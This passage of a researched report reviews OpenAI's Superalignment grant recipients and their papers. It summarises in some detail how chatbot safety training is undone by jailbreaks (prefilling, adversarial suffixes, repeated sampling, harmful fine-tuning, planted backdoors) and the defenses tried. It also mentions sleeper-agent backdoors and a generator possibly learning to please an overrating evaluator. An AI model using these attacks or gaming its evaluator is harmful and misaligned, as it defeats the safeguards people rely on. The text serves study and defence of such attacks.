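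The work on inconsistent labels is close to weak-to-strong generalization, except that Meng's models would learn from labels with people's mistakes in them rather than a small model's, as Burns's did. Outdated knowledge may be a harder problem than inconsistency. If people labeled a set of astronomy questions before August 2006, their labels would all give nine as the number of planets in the solar system. Nothing in the data would show that the answer had since changed, and Charikar's theorem suggests that a student model is most likely to copy this kind of consistent error.

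Comparing human and AI data matters for the Superalignment team's plan, in which each generation of automated researchers would help align the next.

These aims concern training in general more than alignment. Meng said he wanted new methods for "building superintelligent systems that are both safe and beneficial", but a company that learned to get more out of poor data could build more capable models whether or not they were better aligned. The same is true of much research on weak-to-strong generalization, because success there means drawing more ability out of a strong model.

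The Oxford grant pays for the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, whose research agenda formed the core of the proposal. Philip Torr, a professor of computer vision and machine learning, leads the project and supervises Venhoff with Christian Schroeder de Witt. Ani Calinescu, from Oxford's computer science department, is also on the team. The university did not state the grant's amount.

Their subject is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps by which a model reaches its output. This goes further than the probes researchers use as lie detectors, which pick up a signal inside the model. If researchers could trace how the model uses that signal, they would have a better chance of telling whether the signal represents an intention to lie.

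### Piecing together a list of recipients

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of Fast Grants recipients. The nearest equivalent is the 2024 tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit, which lists fourteen awards but does not describe the research. By contrast, UK AISI, which runs The Alignment Project, published a list of that fund's first 60 projects.

According to the University of Virginia, OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, which fits the acceptance rate of "below 2%" that Oxford reported. If OpenAI spent the full $10 million on those 50, the average award was $200,000, the amount Meng received. The fourteen awards on the tax return averaged about $352,000, so the other 36 would have averaged about $141,000. Many of those were probably $150,000 graduate fellowships or grants near the $100,000 minimum. These estimates are rough because the 50 may not include the fellowships and OpenAI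 may have paid some grants in installments.

Besides the two university announcements, four papers mention the OpenAI grants in their acknowledgments. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) credits a Fast Grant to two of its authors, Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, who were both at Princeton. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), by Zhiqing Sun and colleagues, credits the program with supporting the work as a whole. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), with experiments run at Harvard, lists Fast Grant support for three of its authors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists "an OpenAI Superalignment grant" for one author.

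| Recipients | Subject | Closest priority in OpenAI's call |
|---|---|---|
| Yu Meng, Virginia | Training on imperfect and changing data | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| Oxford's Department of Engineering Science | How language models reason internally | Interpretability |
| Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, Princeton | Why chatbots' safety training is easy to undo | Adversarial robustness |
| Zhiqing Sun and colleagues | Using easy problems to train models for hard ones | Weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight |
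| Three authors of the embeddings paper | How different models represent words | Interpretability |
| One author of the governance paper | Not stated | Not stated |

If each row stands for one award, the table covers six of the 50. It overrepresents university researchers who publish papers and whose employers publicize grants. It probably omits many of the graduate fellows, whose universities had less reason to announce the awards because OpenAI hoped to pay the compute money directly to the fellows. Independent researchers and small nonprofits may also have had nobody to write a press release.

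Researchers whose projects failed are probably missing too. OpenAI expected grantees to make their results public, but a project that found nothing may have ended in a short write-up that few people noticed. Others may have published without naming the program. OpenAI generally treated its university funding as a gift, so some recipients may not have had to acknowledge the funding.

The governance paper's acknowledgment reveals little about what the grant was for. It identifies the recipient by initials, RS, and lists Stanford Data Science as another source of RS's support. The other authors had different funders. OpenAI's call was for technical work on alignment, so it may well have funded RS for a different project.

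### Safety training that stops after a few words

Of the confirmed recipients, Qi and Panda have the most detailed results on one of OpenAI's priorities. Qi and colleagues studied why it is so easy to *jailbreak* a chatbot, which means getting it to break its safety rules. They concluded that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which they called *shallow safety alignment*. A chatbot learns to open with "I cannot" when someone asks for something dangerous, and a sentence that starts that way usually continues as a refusal. Once past the opening, the chatbot behaves much more like a model without safety training.

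They tested models on 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chatbot whose weights Meta had released, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The original Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining how refusals continue.

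To find out whether safety training uses this shortcut, the researchers gave the safety-trained and original versions of each model the same harmful answers and compared their predictions for each successive token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the safety-trained model gives a token, q is the probability the original model gives it, and the sum covers every possible next token. Suppose the only possible first tokens are "I" and "Sure". The safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 96% and 4%, while the original gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.96 × ln(4.8) + 0.04 × ln(0.05), or about 1.39. If the two models make identical predictions later in the answer, the divergence there is 0.

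For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. The way developers train chatbots could explain this. People who write example answers do not begin explaining how to build a bomb and then change their minds, so the examples never include a recovery from a bad start. In RLHF, the model trains on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the training almost never penalizes what would come next.

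Shallow alignment would explain why several quite different attacks work:

- *Prefilling.* The attacker writes the first words of the chatbot's answer. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.
- *Adversarial suffixes.* A computer searches for a string of text that, when added to the request, makes the chatbot likely to begin with something like "Sure, here is".
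- *Repeated sampling.* The attacker asks many times, with settings that make the output more random, until one answer happens not to begin with a refusal.
- *Fine-tuning.* The attacker trains the chatbot further on harmful examples. With 100 examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates to its parameters, and its predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

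Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they trained the model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so that it learned to recover. This training changed the model's predictions further into the response and often made it more resistant to the first three attacks.

The other was aimed at fine-tuning. Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can undo the safety training, sometimes by accident. The researchers changed the fine-tuning so that it had less and less effect on a token as the model's prediction moved away from the original. Each token's effect on the update is multiplied by a weight:

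weight = 2 / (1 + (new probability / original probability)^β)

When fine-tuning starts, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. A higher β makes the weight fall faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose fine-tuning has raised a harmful token's probability from 1% to 10%. If it is the third token in the answer, the weight is 2/(1 + 10²), or about 0.02, so further training hardly changes the token's probability. If it is the fiftieth, the weight is still about 0.89. Customers can therefore change most of an answer but have little effect on how it begins.

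The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers under attack and after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| A planted backdoor, with the trigger present | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
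| Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School math problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Qi and colleagues described the constrained models as about as useful as the others, which is true for summaries and database queries but not for Llama in math. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's math accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. Gemma did no worse in math with the constraint, but it also had less to gain from it on harmless tasks, since ordinary fine-tuning on them barely affected its safety.

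The constraint works only if the company controls the fine-tuning, because anyone who has downloaded a model can leave it out. The researchers also warned that attackers might find ways around both remedies. Their tests used small models from 2023 and early 2024.

Qi's constraint would probably do little to stop someone from planting the kind of backdoor studied in *Sleeper Agents*, the experiment in which a hidden behavior survived safety training. In Qi's backdoor test, the model refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The trigger changed how the answer began, which is what the constraint protects. The models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote working programs with security holes, and a hole may come hundreds of tokens into a program, where the constraint is weakest.

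Other researchers were still using the idea two years later. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a method called Staged-Competence with direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It measured how strongly each method made models avoid each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with Staged-Competence and 3.3 with direct preference optimization. The Staged-Competence models also resisted prefilling better, as Qi's account predicts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a paper on safety in reasoning models, cites Qi's work too.

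### Training on easy problems to solve hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* studies a subject that Leike thought researchers had neglected. Most of its experiments use math problems of five difficulty levels. Sun and his colleagues used human supervision only for levels 1 to 3 and then tested their models on all five.

They trained a *generator* to write solutions and an *evaluator* to score them. The main kind of evaluator, a process reward model, scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The researchers hoped that an evaluator trained on easy problems would recognize a good solution to a hard problem, even if the generator rarely wrote one. They used the evaluator to choose the best of several attempts and to provide the reward when they trained the generator by reinforcement learning.

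One group of grantees found that evaluators generalized from easy to hard problems better than generators did. This supports Leike's view that judging work is easier than doing it, although the evaluators were AI models and the problems had definite answers.

Their best generators solved 34.0% of the math problems, compared with 33.0% for the previous best reinforcement learning result, which came from a model trained on all five levels. But the separate scores for easy and hard problems are less impressive. The table shows the results for generators first trained on MetaMath, a set of math problems. "Imitation" means training on worked solutions, and PPO and iterative DPO are two forms of reinforcement learning.

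| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Imitation, easy levels only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy questions | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO on all questions | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Iterative DPO on easy questions | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Iterative DPO on all questions | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

Compared with imitation on the easy levels, the best methods scored almost ten percentage points higher on easy problems but only 1.1 points higher on hard ones, or about three more hard problems on a test of 500 problems. Most of the improvement therefore came from problems that people had supervised.

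The runs on all questions are closest to the situation that worried the Superalignment team, because the generator had only the evaluator's scores to learn from on the hard questions. PPO did slightly better with the hard questions included, but that run also used the evaluator's step-by-step scores and the easy-question run did not, so it is unclear which change helped. Iterative DPO used those scores in both runs, and adding the hard questions reduced its accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

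The drop may have occurred because the generator learned to write solutions that the evaluator overrated, a risk that the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong experiments had not tested. A single comparison is not enough to confirm this.

Choosing among several attempts worked better, at least for programming. The researchers trained Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter programming model, on introductory problems only. When it wrote one program per problem, it solved 6.0% of interview-level problems and 1% of competition problems. When an evaluator also trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs, the rates rose to 10.7% and 3%. A model trained on problems of all levels solved 5.0% and 2% when it wrote one program per problem.

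The last comparison favors the easy-trained model because it had 16 attempts. The competition result is also weak evidence, since the difference between 1% and 3% of 100 problems is only two programs. The improvement on the 300 interview-level problems is more convincing.

Sun and his colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only certain model sizes, datasets and kinds of reasoning. They also decided when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on a separate set of problems with known answers. A developer working on questions that nobody can answer could run this check only on easier problems, which might not show when performance on the hard ones began to fall.

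### How different models represent words

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* is more basic research. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before a language model's layers process it. Each model learns its own numbers, so researchers cannot compare them directly, but the relationships between tokens may still be similar. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "carburetor" in two models, their embeddings have some geometry in common.

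This could eventually help with lie detection. Researchers now fit a probe to each model separately, but if models organized their activations alike, researchers might be able to translate a probe from one model to another. A study of embeddings is still far from that, because a model that represents its own dishonesty probably does so in later layers. The project fits OpenAI's interpretability priority but does not study deception itself.

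### What the grants paid for and what happened next

A paper that thanks OpenAI for a grant did not necessarily depend on it. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* first appeared in March 2024, the month in which OpenAI had promised to answer applicants, so most of the original work must have been done before any grant money arrived. Qi and colleagues published in June, less than two months after the date by which OpenAI hoped to pay, so they had probably also started before the money arrived. The embeddings paper came out in March 2025, so it is the most likely of the three to include work that the grant paid for, but two of that paper's three grant recipients also credited Open Philanthropy and two other funders.

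In these cases OpenAI seems to have backed researchers who were already working on suitable questions. Qi and Panda had published on jailbreaking in 2023, and Qi had helped create the set of 330 harmful requests used in the 2024 paper. Torr described the Oxford award as adding to his group's existing work on AI safety. This is a reasonable way to choose grantees in a hurry, but it differs from the call's emphasis on newcomers. The money may also have supported later papers that are harder to connect to the program.

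None of the projects with a known subject set out to study models with hidden motives. Oxford's interpretability research comes closest, since it could help reveal what a model is really doing. Qi's paper concerns models that look safe in ordinary tests but fail elsewhere because of a shortcut in training, which can happen without the model having a goal of its own. The other projects are about getting better results from limited supervision or understanding how models represent language. This is consistent with the call for proposals, which never mentioned deceptive alignment, but six awards out of 50 are too few to show that OpenAI funded no work on it.

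There is much less evidence about the recipients' later careers. The announcements and acknowledgments show where people worked when they won the grants or published the papers, but not where they went afterwards. Venhoff's case is the easiest to project. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so if he started in 2024, he would finish in 2027 or 2028, around or after the mid-2027 deadline that the Superalignment team had set itself.

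Neither Virginia nor Oxford mentioned the team's dissolution in its announcement. The dissolution may not have affected the confirmed recipients much, because most of them worked in university groups with their own supervisors and colleagues, and several had other funding. It was most likely to affect those who needed the team's advice, such as graduate fellows and researchers new to alignment, but they are also the most likely to be absent from the list of confirmed recipients.
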